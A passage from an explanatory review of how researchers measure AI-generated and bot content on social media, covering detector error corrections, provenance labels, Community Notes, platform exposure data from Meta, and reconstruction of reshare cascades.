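Wu and colleagues kept only posts of at least 50 words. Gueorguieva and colleagues dropped texts under 70 tokens, the minimum for Pangram. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models process, and 70 of them make roughly 50 English words.)

Short posts are harder to classify than articles because they contain fewer statistical clues. If certain telltale words made up 1% of human writing and 3% of AI writing, a 500-word article would contain about five of them if a person wrote it and about fifteen if a model did. Flagging every article with ten or more would catch 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flag 3% of the human ones. A 20-word reply by either would usually contain none. Flagging every reply with at least one would catch only 46% of the AI replies and wrongly flag 18% of the human ones. Real detectors use far more clues than this, but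 a short post still contains fewer of them.

The filter excludes many social media posts. Gueorguieva and colleagues could analyse 104,098 images from candidates' X accounts but only 15,714 texts. They advise caution even with those, because Pangram works best on texts with complete sentences and more than 100 words. Replies are often shorter still. Cyabra found most of the inauthentic midterm activity it identified in candidates' reply sections, so text detectors are weakest where people most suspect bots. Studies of long posts can't show how often replies are AI-generated, because people who write at length may use AI more or less often than people who write one-line replies.

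### Correcting for detector error

The correction from the bot example also works for posts. Researchers usually write it with sensitivity, which is the detection rate, and specificity, which is the share of human posts that the detector correctly leaves alone (one minus the false-positive rate):

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% would be a good one. If it flags 1.4% of posts as AI-generated, the true share is (0.014 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.004 / 0.79, or about 0.5%. If it flags 12%, the true share is 0.11 / 0.79, or about 14%. The same detector therefore overstates the true share almost threefold in the first case and understates it in the second. The two flagged shares are close to published figures for text and images on X during the 2024 US election.

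Small changes in the assumptions show which error matters in each case:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if 1.4% flagged | True share if 12% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.5% | 1.1% | 14.5% |
| 80% | 99% | 0.5% | 13.9% |
| 80% | 98.6% | 0% | 13.5% |
| 60% | 99% | 0.7% | 18.6% |

Lowering the specificity by less than one percentage point reduces the low estimate from 1.1% to zero but barely changes the high one, which depends more on sensitivity. A low estimate is therefore reliable only if the specificity has been measured precisely, which takes a large test. If a detector wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 posts known to be human, its measured false-positive rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. If 1.4% of posts are flagged, the true share could still be either zero or 1.2%.

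Old posts are an easy source of text that people almost certainly wrote. To check the detector EditLens, Wu and colleagues compared recent LinkedIn posts with a sample from 2012 to 2022, nearly all of it older than ChatGPT, and found that the recent posts scored 0.91 standard deviations higher. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a random recent post would outscore a random old one about 74% of the time. The gap is good evidence that the detector picks up something that changed after 2022. Estimating the percentage of AI posts also requires the share of old posts that exceed the chosen cut-off, which is the false-positive rate on the same platform. That rate may be too low for recent posts, because people who now read AI-written text every day may have picked up some of its habits.

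Many studies report precision instead, meaning the share of flagged posts that are AI-generated. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) used a detector for X posts with a precision between 0.87 and 0.97, accepting more misses to avoid accusing legitimate users. That trade-off is sensible when the aim is to accuse someone. But because of the base-rate problem, precision falls where AI posts are rarer than they were in the test. If half of the test posts were AI-generated and a detector caught half of those with 90% precision, its precision would be about 16% in a feed where 2% of posts are AI-generated.

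### Images and video

Some researchers train a classifier to detect AI-generated images, while others ask a general-purpose AI model whether an image looks AI-generated. Gueorguieva and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which flagged 6.1% of the images from candidates' X accounts. They tested the model on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them labeled AI-generated. Its answers matched the labels for 78.3% of the 340 images. Another 16.5% were AI images that it missed, and 5.2% were false alarms.

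These percentages add up to 100, so they must be shares of all 340 images. That means about 18 of the 170 genuine images were wrongly labelled as AI-generated, a specificity of about 90%, and 56 of the 170 AI images were missed, a sensitivity of about 67%. The correction then gives (0.061 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.67 + 0.90 − 1), or roughly −7%.

The share cannot be negative, so the model must have wrongly flagged a smaller proportion of the campaign pictures than of the test pictures. The test labels may also contain mistakes. If the model raised no false alarms on the campaign pictures, the true share would be 0.061 / 0.67, or 9%, so the test is compatible with any share from zero to 9%. Gueorguieva and colleagues regard the model as conservative because it missed more images than it wrongly flagged in a sample where half of the images were AI-generated. Where AI images are rare, false alarms can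 still outnumber correct detections.

The reported rise in detectable AI content between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and state legislatures is more reliable than the estimated level in either year, provided that the false-alarm rate stayed constant.

Automated video detectors look for inconsistencies in facial expressions or lighting, or for sound that doesn't match the picture. They often lack accuracy and robustness, according to *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025). This is one reason several studies of video rely on people or on marks that come with the file.

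### Marks and labels

A provenance mark records where a file came from. The best-known standard, Content Credentials, attaches metadata to an image or video, which a platform can read on upload and use to label the file for users. The EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI require companies that offer generative AI tools to put machine-readable marks on their output. According to Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, China is the only country with nationwide rules that require labels on all types of publicly posted AI content. They reviewed 40 popular social media platforms in 2025 and found that just over two-thirds had explicit policies on AI-generated content.

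If a file has such a mark, AI was almost certainly involved. A missing mark proves very little, because a screenshot leaves the metadata behind, many models never add any, and text pasted into a post has no file to attach it to. For the correction, this means that marks have a specificity near 100% and a low, unknown sensitivity, so a count of marked posts is a minimum for the number of AI-generated posts.

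Platforms also ask users to declare AI content themselves. In June 2025 the research group AI Forensics checked how well this worked. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland, and identified posts with AI imagery by hand. TikTok or the poster had labelled only about half of those on TikTok. On Instagram the figure was 23% (three of 13 posts), with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5% to 54%.

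A label can also be hard to find. TikTok accepts a hashtag as disclosure, even one at the end of a long description that users have to expand. Instagram's label did not appear on the web version.

The true labelling rate is probably lower than these figures, because annotators easily recognise a labelled video as AI-generated but count an unlabelled one only if they notice that it is artificial. They therefore miss the most convincing unlabelled videos. If annotators found 100 AI videos, 50 of them labelled, and missed another 25 unlabelled ones, the true rate would be 50 out of 125, or 40%, rather than 50%.

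Among American politicians, disclosure seems to be rarer still. Gueorguieva and colleagues examined 505 X posts with images that their model had flagged as AI-generated, and found no disclosure from the candidate or the platform. They found only one disclosure across all the campaign websites. However, an unknown number of the images in the X posts may be ordinary photographs with nothing to disclose, so those posts are weaker evidence than they seem. A missing label is also not necessarily illegal. About half of US states have laws on AI in elections, but most cover only "materially deceptive" content, often only in the last one to four months before a vote.

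### Community Notes as a source of labels

On X, users can write a note explaining why a post is misleading, and other users rate it. The note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Drolsbach and colleagues used these notes to find AI-generated misinformation without running a detector on the posts. They collected 94,343 helpful notes on 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025 and used a language model, Google's Gemma 3, to classify whether each note described the post as AI-generated. This method uses information the note's author had that the image alone would not reveal, such as where the original photograph appeared.

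This method classified 6,024 posts, or 7.33%, as AI-generated. Three trained reviewers then chose which post in each of 100 pairs seemed more likely to be AI-generated. Across all the labels the team checked this way, including topic and tone, the reviewers agreed with the model 83% to 99% of the time. Choosing between two posts is easier than judging one alone, and guessing would produce 50% agreement.

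The 7.33% is a share of misleading posts that received a helpful note, which are a small and unusual selection of posts on X. The selection leaves out AI-generated posts that are true or merely entertaining, false posts that nobody wrote a note about, and posts whose notes never got enough agreement, which may be common for partisan claims. People probably write notes mostly about posts that many users have seen, so false posts that few people saw are missing too.

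The largest gap in the Community Notes data is AI-written text. Of the AI-generated posts, 12.6% contained no image or video, compared with 30.2% of the others. The notes identified AI in about 3% of the posts without media and 9% of the posts with images. People who post false claims as text may seldom use AI, but it is at least as likely that note writers don't mention it, because they can correct a false statistic without discussing who or what wrote it. Community Notes are therefore a reasonable source for comparing fake pictures with other misinformation, but a poor one for estimating how much false text comes from language models.

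### Finding campaigns in unreliable detections

Errors on single posts matter less when the goal is to detect a campaign. For example, if a topic gets 1,000 human posts an hour, a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags about 100 of them. If an operator then adds 100 AI-generated posts in an hour, the detector flags about 180. If all 1,100 posts were human, it would flag about 110, give or take 10, so an analyst can be almost certain that something happened, even though fewer than half of the flagged posts are AI-generated. If the operator adds only ten posts, the total rises by about eight, which is within the normal variation.

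Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) showed in *Lost in Transformation* that they could detect campaigns in practice using unreliable classifiers, as long as the campaigns spread a large amount of artificial content at the same time.

One member of that team has since extended the idea in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026), which the journal *PLOS ONE* published on 25 November 2026. Grimme first ran a controlled test, hiding GPT-written messages in streams of real posts. A detector built on RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that researchers often retrain to classify text, was the best of several at recognising single messages. When Grimme then grouped the detections by time, user and topic, the planted campaigns showed up clearly.

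The method detected growing amounts of AI-generated content in data from the 2024 US presidential election, as well as coordinated activity across users, time windows and emerging topics.

The controlled test is the stronger evidence because Grimme knew which messages were artificial, and nobody knows this about the election posts. If thousands of supporters separately ask a chatbot for a post after a debate, the detections will also cluster in time and topic, with no operator involved. False alarms can cluster too, for example when many people paste the same formal press release. The planted messages came from GPT, but real operators also use other models, as IntelEye did with DeepSeek, and a detector may be less sensitive to those.

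As with the replies in Georgia, a single operator becomes the more likely explanation if the same accounts keep appearing together, here in flagged clusters on unrelated topics.

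## Counting what users see

A detector classifies whatever posts a researcher gives it, so an estimate of AI content depends on how the researcher collected the posts as well as on the detector. The usual ways of collecting them record different things:

| Method | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of published posts | Each post once | How many people saw it |
| Browser extension | Posts that appeared on volunteers' screens | Phone apps, and everyone who didn't volunteer |
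| Test account or search | Posts that a platform offers to a user with no history | The effect of a real user's past behaviour |
| Platform's view log | Each display of each post to each user | Whatever the platform did not identify, keep or release |

Most published estimates of AI content in feeds come from the first three methods, none of which counts the views of a whole population.

### Samples of published posts

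The simplest method is to sample what has been published, regardless of who saw it. *How much of the internet is written with AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) used a detector called Open Pangram to check almost half a million English-language web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that about 10% of the pages from July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship, compared with 2% five years earlier. The share was more than a third among pages published since ChatGPT came out, and the overall figure is lower because the archive holds many older pages. Both figures count every page equally, however many people visit it, so neither measures how much of what people read is written with AI.

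In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) analysed 24.7 million posts and about 2.5 million images that 3.1 million users shared on X from July to September 2024. The dataset was built from keywords about the 2024 US presidential election. A retrained RoBERTa model flagged 1.37% of the texts as AI-generated, and OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged 12.33% of the images. Detector error could account for all of the text figure but only part of the image figure.

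They also report that about 3% of text sharers posted 80% of the AI-generated texts, and that 10% of image sharers posted 80% of the AI-generated images. These percentages must refer to everyone who posted any text or image about the election, so they represent more accounts than they may seem to. They are impossible for the smaller group who posted AI content. The detector flagged about 339,000 texts from 170,980 users. If 3% of those users had posted 80% of the texts, the other 166,000 would have posted only 68,000, although each had posted at least one.

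Three per cent of the 3.1 million users is about 93,000 accounts, with roughly three AI-generated texts each. Only 5.5% of users posted any AI-generated text, so these accounts are more than half of those that did. The same calculation for images gives about 38,000 accounts with six AI-generated images each. AI content came from a minority of users, but that was still a large number of accounts, and most of them posted very little of it.

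Chen and colleagues identified 303 "superspreaders", the 1% of accounts whose AI posts other users had reposted most consistently. Among those that spread images, 82.8% paid for X Premium, which gives subscribers priority in replies and searches. Their posts may therefore have made up a larger share of views than of posts, but the dataset can't show by how much. The dataset also ends five weeks before the election, and the detectors did not assess whether any post was false.

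### What volunteers scroll past

A browser extension can get closer to the feed because it reads the same pages as the user. *FakeZero* (2025), which looks for misinformation on Facebook and X, is a typical example. Its script detects new posts as the page loads them and processes only those that enter the visible part of the window. It tries to open any "See more" link to get the full text, drops short messages, and gives each text a code so that it can skip repeats.

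The extension opens "See more", so it classifies text the user may never have read. It also skips duplicates, which saves computing time but discards the number of times a post appeared.

Extensions also break easily, because they find posts by looking for particular names in the page's code, and a platform can change those names at any time. *Social-Annotate* (2026), an extension that lets volunteers label posts and accounts in their own timelines, is designed to cope with such changes. Its developers expect AI agents to make adapting it easier.

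The largest extension-based estimate of AI text comes from Pangram, the detection company. It launched a Chrome extension in April 2026 that scans posts as users scroll, and asked users for permission to analyse the results. In July it published an analysis of 1,002,627 posts from five platforms. According to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*, 13.8% of the posts were AI-generated, rising to 25.72% of posts over 250 words. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the breakdown by platform:

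| Platform | AI-generated, 50–250 words | AI-generated, over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

The detector classified 23.9% of X's long-form "articles" as fully AI-generated and another 22.9% as mixed or AI-assisted, so including the latter nearly doubles the share.

The average also depends on which sites the volunteers used. About a third of the posts came from LinkedIn, a larger share than in most people's social media use. On Reddit alone, the rate was 4.4%. Replies made up 72% of the Reddit posts, and people wrote 98.1% of them, but 11.6% of the posts that started threads were AI-generated. Someone who skims Reddit's front page therefore sees a larger share of AI writing than someone who reads the discussions.

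The published figures are slightly inconsistent. If LinkedIn supplied a third of the scanned posts and at least 30% of its posts were AI-generated, it contributed at least 10 of the 13.8 percentage points, or at least 72% of all the AI-generated posts. Pangram reported 62%. LinkedIn's share of the scans may have been below 29%, or Pangram may have defined AI content differently for different figures. The discrepancy is too small to change the ranking of the platforms.

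404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* describes its results as a measure of what users "actually see". This is nearly right, because every post in the data appeared on at least one volunteer's screen, so the analysis excludes spam that nobody encounters. But Pangram counted each post only once, however many volunteers saw it. If 14 of 100 posts are AI-generated, and three volunteers saw each human post while one saw each AI post, the AI posts got 14 of 272 views, or 5%. If three volunteers saw each AI post and one saw each human post, the AI posts got 42 of 128 views, or 33%. Pangram's method would give 14% in both cases. The difference matters less if volunteers rarely saw the same posts.

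Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from a high figure. It also used to advertise on 404 Media, as the article discloses. The company puts its false-positive rate at 1 in 10,000, but even a rate of 1 in 100 would leave the figure for long posts at about 25%. The choice of volunteers is a bigger source of uncertainty.

Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media that the figures are probably a "lower bound", because people who install an AI detector care more than most about AI content and are more likely to block or mute those who post it. This is plausible, but people whose feeds are full of AI writing also have more reason to install a detector, which could bias the figures upward. People who spend the working day in a desktop browser are probably overrepresented too, and they may use LinkedIn more than others do. Chrome extensions don't run in phone apps, where much scrolling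 happens.

Originality.ai, a detection company, found a higher share in a different LinkedIn sample, classifying 53.7% of 3,368 long posts from 99 influential profiles as likely AI-written (PPC Land reports both analyses). Influential people may use AI more, or the detectors may differ. Either way, it seems safe to say that a large share of long LinkedIn posts are AI-generated. Applying the 13.8% to social media as a whole is much less safe, because the sample behind it contains no posts from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and none under 50 words.

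### Test accounts and searches

For video, researchers mostly open new accounts and record what the platform shows them. Stanusch and colleagues chose search results over feeds for their June 2025 audit because a feed depends on the user's past activity, which would partly determine the share of AI videos in it. They searched hashtags from new accounts in three European countries, and two people coded each result without seeing its labels or hashtags. The coders disagreed on about 4% of the items and settled those by discussion.

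About 25% of the TikTok results contained AI imagery. On Instagram the share was roughly 2% to 5%, depending on which of the audit's figures is used. More than 80% of the AI results on TikTok came from accounts that posted mainly or only AI content, apparently with much of the process automated.

The team chose topics partly because AI images about them had already gone viral, such as the picture of the pope in a designer coat, so the 25% figure is probably higher than the rate for TikTok searches in general. It also includes repeat appearances of the same video under other hashtags or in other countries, which made up 31% of the TikTok results. Including duplicates is reasonable for measuring what searchers come across, but not for measuring how many AI videos there are. Much of the AI content the coders found was satire, or illustration for history and health videos. The audit describes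 two potentially problematic cases of plausible disinformation, one of them an AI-generated explosion that TikTok users had reshared as real footage from Iran.

*The TikTok AI Slop Report*, by Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, measures AI content in a TikTok feed using data from May 2026. Kapwing opened one new account, scrolled through the first 500 videos and classified 294 (59%) as "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality AI content. A subheading in the report gives "one in three", which doesn't match this count. For an earlier report, Kapwing did the same with a new YouTube account and classified 104 of 500 Shorts (21%) as AI slop.

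The 500 videos all came from one account whose feed was adapting as it scrolled, so they were not independent, and the usual margin of error of about four percentage points does not apply to the 59% figure. If the person counting lingered on suspicious videos to judge them, the algorithm may have registered that as interest and shown more of them. Ten accounts with 50 videos each would have been much more informative than one account with 500. Kapwing also judged the videos by eye, so an AI video good enough to fool its staff counted as human-made.

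Its larger sample shows how much a user's interests matter. Staff checked 10,742 videos on the pages of popular tags in 20 categories. Slop made up 57.4% of the children's videos and 35% of those on science and education, but 1.3% of those on fashion. A new account has no interests yet, so TikTok gives it a mix of generally popular videos. Neither the 59% nor the search audit's 25% is an estimate of what an average TikTok user sees, and the methods are too different for the two figures to show a trend.

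### Platforms' own counts

Platforms log every view and can decide which figures to publish. In August 2026, LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said that members' views of what the company classifies as AI slop were down 40% from a few weeks earlier, as Rogelberg reported. This figure measures exposure, but it is hard to interpret without a starting level. Views of slop could have fallen from 20% of all views to 12%, or from 1% to 0.6%. Anyone using the figure would also need to know how LinkedIn defines slop and whether its classifier changed during those weeks.

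Much fuller viewing records exist for deceptive networks. In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Appel, Kim and colleagues analysed Meta's records for all of its active adult users in the United States, about 250 million on Facebook and 160 million on Instagram. Earlier researchers without such access had to infer exposure from who followed or mentioned an account. Meta paid for the project and employs some of the authors, but the team registered its analysis plan in advance and academics had final control of the paper.

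The data cover 49 networks that Meta had removed for hiding who ran them and that targeted Americans between 26 June 2020 and 15 February 2021. Thirteen belonged to Meta's political category, coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The other 36 were businesses, many in the Balkans and South Asia, that used politics to attract clicks. Together the networks ran 4,101 Facebook accounts and 613 Instagram accounts, and published about 98,600 posts.

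Their posts reached 36.8 million people on Facebook, or 14.6% of active adults, and 3 million on Instagram, or 1.9%. Including people who saw only the networks' advertisements raises the Facebook total to 37.3 million. Most of this was the work of three Facebook networks, which account for more than 70% of everyone reached on either platform:

- Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA, reached 13.4 million people. Its workers posted opinions through invented profiles.
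- A group in Kosovo reached 10.5 million. It used six fake accounts and a comedy page it had taken over to post memes and links to copied Fox News articles.
- Another profit-seeking network reached 9.7 million.

Many of the other networks reached almost nobody, with eight on Facebook and 16 on Instagram having fewer than 1,000 viewers each. Counting networks or fake accounts would therefore have been a poor way to measure exposure. The best-known foreign operations were also small here, and none of the Russian networks was among the three largest.

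The large networks reached people mainly through reshares by outsiders. Rally Forge's own accounts reached 1.3 million people. Another 12.1 million, or 90% of its audience, saw its posts only because unaffiliated users, pages or groups had reshared them. About 5.7% of the Facebook users who saw network posts reshared one. Exceptions included a network that reached 2.2 million people directly on Facebook. On Instagram, where resharing works differently, the largest network reached 2.8 million people directly.

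Meta had also run experiments in 2020 that gave some volunteers a chronological feed or one without reshares. Both changes reduced exposure to the networks, but they also reduced overall Facebook use. Too few participants had seen network posts for Appel and colleagues to determine whether exposure fell by more than overall use.

### From reach to dose

Each of the 37 million people may have seen only one post in eight months. The total is the number most likely to appear in a headline, but to estimate an effect on beliefs, a researcher also needs the dose, meaning how much each person saw.

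The Facebook posts had 175.24 million views, so the average person reached saw 175.24 / 36.79 = 4.8 of them. The average hides a wide spread, because 1% of active users received 55% of the views. From the published totals one can work out the dose for that 1% and for everyone else the networks reached:

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 36.8 million | 3.0 million |
| Views | 175.2 million | 69.7 million |
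| Views per person reached | 4.8 | 23.4 |
| Share of views going to the top 1% of active users | 55% | 96% |
| Views per person in the top 1% | 38 | 42 |
| Views per person among the others reached | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The typical Facebook user the networks reached saw about two of their posts in eight months. The 2.5 million most exposed users saw 38 each, or about one every six days. A study that treats all 37 million users as equally exposed will probably miss any effect that requires repeated exposure.

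Much of the difference between Instagram's 96% and Facebook's 55% comes from the denominator. Only 1.85% of Instagram users saw any network post, so the top 1% includes more than half of everyone reached. Even if each of those people had seen the same number of posts, the top 1% would have received 54% of the views, compared with 7% on Facebook. The doses in the last two rows of the table are almost the same on both platforms, but a larger proportion of Instagram's viewers were heavily exposed, which is why the average viewer saw 23.4 posts on Instagram and 4.8 on Facebook.

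Dose also depends on what else people see. Appel and colleagues had individual records from volunteers who agreed to share their data. Among those who saw any network post in the 41 days before the election, such posts made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they saw on Facebook. At that share, someone who saw one network post would have seen about 330 political posts in all, or eight a day. At the 99th percentile, the share was 3%. Political content was less than 10% of what Facebook users saw, so network posts made up on average roughly 0.03% of everything in the feed, or three posts in 10,000.

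The 0.3% may be too low because the volunteers were not typical. Only 7% of them were 65 or older, compared with 13% of active users, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans. The people the networks reached tended to be older and conservative, to spend more time on Facebook, and to see more content from untrustworthy sources. A small share also doesn't prove a small effect, since one memorable false story could matter more than hundreds of forgettable posts.

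The same volunteers had answered surveys, so the team could compare people who had seen posts from two of the profit-seeking networks with people who had not. Those who had seen the posts were worse at telling true claims from false ones, but most of the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for pre-existing differences such as politics, age and trust in the media. The researchers warn against concluding either that the networks changed beliefs or that they didn't, because the estimates are very sensitive to unmeasured traits. They note, as an example, that people who distrusted the media and approved of Donald Trump were more likely both to click on one network's posts and to doubt the election result.

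The exposure figures have errors in both directions. They miss some of the networks' reach because Meta can't count networks it never caught and had not kept all the data on those it did catch, and because the analysis leaves out comments, which Rally Forge used heavily. But Facebook counts a view when a post is visible for more than 250 milliseconds, which is hardly enough time to read a headline, so the number of people who took in a post is presumably well below 37 million. Appel and colleagues also could not check Meta's decisions about which accounts belonged to a network, and a wrong decision would move views between the "direct" and "reshared" columns or out of the data.

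None of this estimates exposure to bots, because people wrote and posted the messages in the operations that are described in detail, and there is no figure for the share of accounts that software controlled. The networks hid their identity but did not necessarily post anything false, and they worked before generative AI was widely available. An operator today could write far more than 98,600 posts at little cost. But Rally Forge got nine-tenths of its audience from people it did not control, and publishing more posts would increase that part of its audience only if people wanted to reshare them.

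## Measuring how far automated accounts spread a story

Rally Forge, the marketing firm behind the largest of the 2020 networks, got most of its Facebook audience from strangers who reshared its posts. Bots may also depend on strangers' reshares, so measuring how far they spread a story requires tracing it from account to account. Meta could do this from its own records, but researchers outside the platforms have to infer the path from incomplete data.

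### Rebuilding a cascade

Researchers usually draw a cascade as a tree, with the original post at the root and each reshare attached to the post that led to it. Suppose Ana posts a story, and Ben and a bot reshare it after seeing her post. Dina and Emil reshare it after seeing it on the bot's account, and Farah reshares it after seeing it on Emil's.

The size of this cascade is six, the number of accounts that posted or reshared the story. Size doesn't measure how many people saw it. The cascade's depth, the longest chain of reshares, is three (the bot, then Emil, then Farah). Its maximum breadth, the largest number of accounts at the same distance from Ana, is two. Structural virality is the average distance between any two accounts in the tree, here 2.07 steps. It is low when everyone reshares from one popular account and high when a story passes along chains of accounts. Speed is the time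 a cascade takes to reach a given size or depth.

Most platforms do not publish the tree. X, Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads typically credit every reshare to the original poster, as DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, explain. In that version of Ana's cascade, all five reshares hang directly from her post:

| | True path | Platform's data |
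|---|---|---|
| Size | 6 | 6 |
| Depth | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum breadth | 2 | 5 |
| Structural virality | 2.07 | 1.67 |
| Reshares that came through the bot | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The bot brought in more than half of the reshares but gets credit for none. When a bot writes the original post, its role is overstated instead, because it gets credit for every reshare, including those from people who saw the story on a celebrity's account.

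One way to recover a story's path is to look up whom each resharer follows and attribute the reshare to one of those accounts. But people increasingly see posts from accounts they don't follow. DeVerna and colleagues put the share of such posts in X's "For You" feed at half or more. Facebook's researchers have used clicks instead, but clicks are also ambiguous. If someone reads the story on Ben's page and then presses the reshare button on Ana's, either Ben or Ana could count as the source.

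To find out how much such choices matter, DeVerna and colleagues built a method that makes its assumptions adjustable. It gives every earlier account in the cascade a probability of being the source of a later reshare:

probability = γ × (share of followers) + (1 − γ) × (share of recency)

An account's share of followers is its follower count divided by the total for all the candidates. Its share of recency is calculated the same way from a weight that shrinks as time passes. γ sets the balance between the two shares, and a higher γ gives more weight to followers. Suppose a user reshares a story 600 seconds after Ana's post and 100 seconds after the bot's reshare. Ana has 9,000 followers and the bot has 1,000, so Ana's share of followers is 90%. If the weight falls with the square of the elapsed time, the bot's share of recency is 97%. The probability that Ana was the source is then 68% with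 γ at 0.75 and 25% with γ at 0.25.

Researchers applied nine combinations of settings to 10,000 Twitter cascades from the week of the 2022 US midterms. They ranked accounts by the number of reshares each had prompted and compared that ranking with the one from the platform's data. The correlation was 0.19 to 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order. Under one setting, the lists of the most influential 5% of accounts overlapped by about 10%. On Bluesky the rankings agreed better, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.61.

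Researchers also reconstructed 28,062 older Twitter cascades. For cascades with more than about 100 accounts, two reconstructions of the same cascade usually shared less than a fifth of their links. No one can tell which reconstruction was most accurate, because no platform has released the true paths. The size of a cascade and the time it took to reach that size come directly from the data, so they avoid this problem. Estimates of depth, breadth, structural virality and the influence of any particular bot depend on the researcher's assumptions.

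### The dispute of 2018

Two large Twitter studies published in 2018 seemed to disagree about bots. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) collected 13.6 million tweets from May 2016 to March 2017 that linked to 389,569 articles from 120 websites fact-checkers and news organisations considered unreliable. They classified the accounts with Botometer, a tool developed by their own group at Indiana. It labelled 6% of a random sample of sharers as bots, and these had posted 31% of all the tweets linking to such articles. On those figures, the average flagged account tweeted the links about seven times as often as the average unflagged one.

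"The spread of low-credibility content by social bots" (Shao et al., 2018) argues, mainly from timing, that bots helped low-credibility articles spread on Twitter. Among accounts sharing the 1,000 most viral articles, likely bots were most common in the first few seconds after an article appeared. Likely bots also tended to mention users with many followers. One account sent Donald Trump's handle the same false claim about illegal votes in 19 tweets. People retweeted likely bots almost as often as they retweeted other people, and when likely bots tweeted more about an article, people's tweets about it rose more than proportionally.

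The timing evidence covers only articles that went viral, so it doesn't establish that early bots helped them spread. A website may run an account that automatically tweets each new article within seconds, whether the article later gets 30,000 tweets or three. Showing that early bots help would require comparing articles that had them with similar articles that did not.

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, started from fact-checks. They looked for English-language replies on Twitter that linked to any of six fact-checking sites, found the tweet that each reply answered, and collected its retweets. The result was about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving some 3 million people. The true stories rarely spread to more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely spread to between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about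 six times as long to reach 1,500 people. After allowing for differences between the original posters, such as their followers and activity, the team found that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted. (Here "people" means accounts that took part in a cascade, so the number of viewers would be higher.)

Vosoughi and his colleagues also found that bots accelerated true and false stories at the same rate, and concluded that false news spread further because of people. Vosoughi told MIT News that false news still outpaced true news after the team removed all the bots from the data.

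This result doesn't prove that bots don't matter, although many people have since cited it as proof. Suppose that false stories get 1,500 reshares on average and true ones 1,000, and that bots are responsible for a third of each. Without bots the figures would be 1,000 and 667, so false stories would still get one and a half times as many reshares, even though bots had caused a third of all the spread. Vosoughi and colleagues explained the difference in spread between true and false stories, while Shao and colleagues asked how much bots contribute to the spread of unreliable ones.

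Shao and colleagues gave two other reasons for the disagreement. The MIT team's fact-checked stories were a small subset of what circulated, and the team had not considered bots that reshare links first posted by people. Shao's team also found that people did not respond disproportionately to bots that shared articles from fact-checking sites. But fact-checks are an odd substitute for true news, since few people share them for the same reasons they share a scandal. Both teams relied on Botometer, so its tendency to mistake people for bots affects both results.

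### Size explains most of the shape

Vosoughi and colleagues reported that false cascades were larger, deeper, broader and more viral in structure than true ones, and that true stories took 20 times as long as false ones to reach a depth of ten. This suggested that false stories might spread differently, with more passing from friend to friend. But a cascade of 10,000 accounts will nearly always be deeper than one of 50, so the differences in shape might result from the difference in size.

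To separate the shape of cascades from their size, Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared true and false cascades of the same size, for example 500 accounts each. The differences in shape almost disappeared. For other material, including videos, images and petitions, differences remained after matching, so the method can detect them where they exist. Juul and Ugander concluded that true and false news probably spread in much the same way, and that false news is more infectious.

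In this context infectiousness means the average number of further reshares that one reshare prompts. Call it R. If R is 0.8, one reshare leads to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64, and so on. The total, counting the first, is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

With an R of 0.9, the total would be 10, so a modest increase in the chance that each person reshares can double the size of a cascade without changing the way it spreads. R can't stay above 1 for long, because eventually too few people are left who haven't seen the story.

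The result also means the shape of a cascade is poor evidence of bots. An unusually deep or broad cascade may just be a large one, and in most public data the measured depth depends partly on how the cascade was reconstructed.

### Which accounts get reshared

If bots are important spreaders, other users should reshare their posts often. González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) tested this in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, using two protests that news reports had linked to bots. About 630,000 Twitter users posted about the Catalan independence referendum of October 2017, and about 880,000 about the French Yellow Vests movement of late 2018. The researchers ran their own bot detector and divided the accounts into people, unverified bots, and verified accounts with bot-like behaviour. The last group, which they called "media", consisted of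 news organisations, journalists and public figures and made up less than 1% of the accounts.

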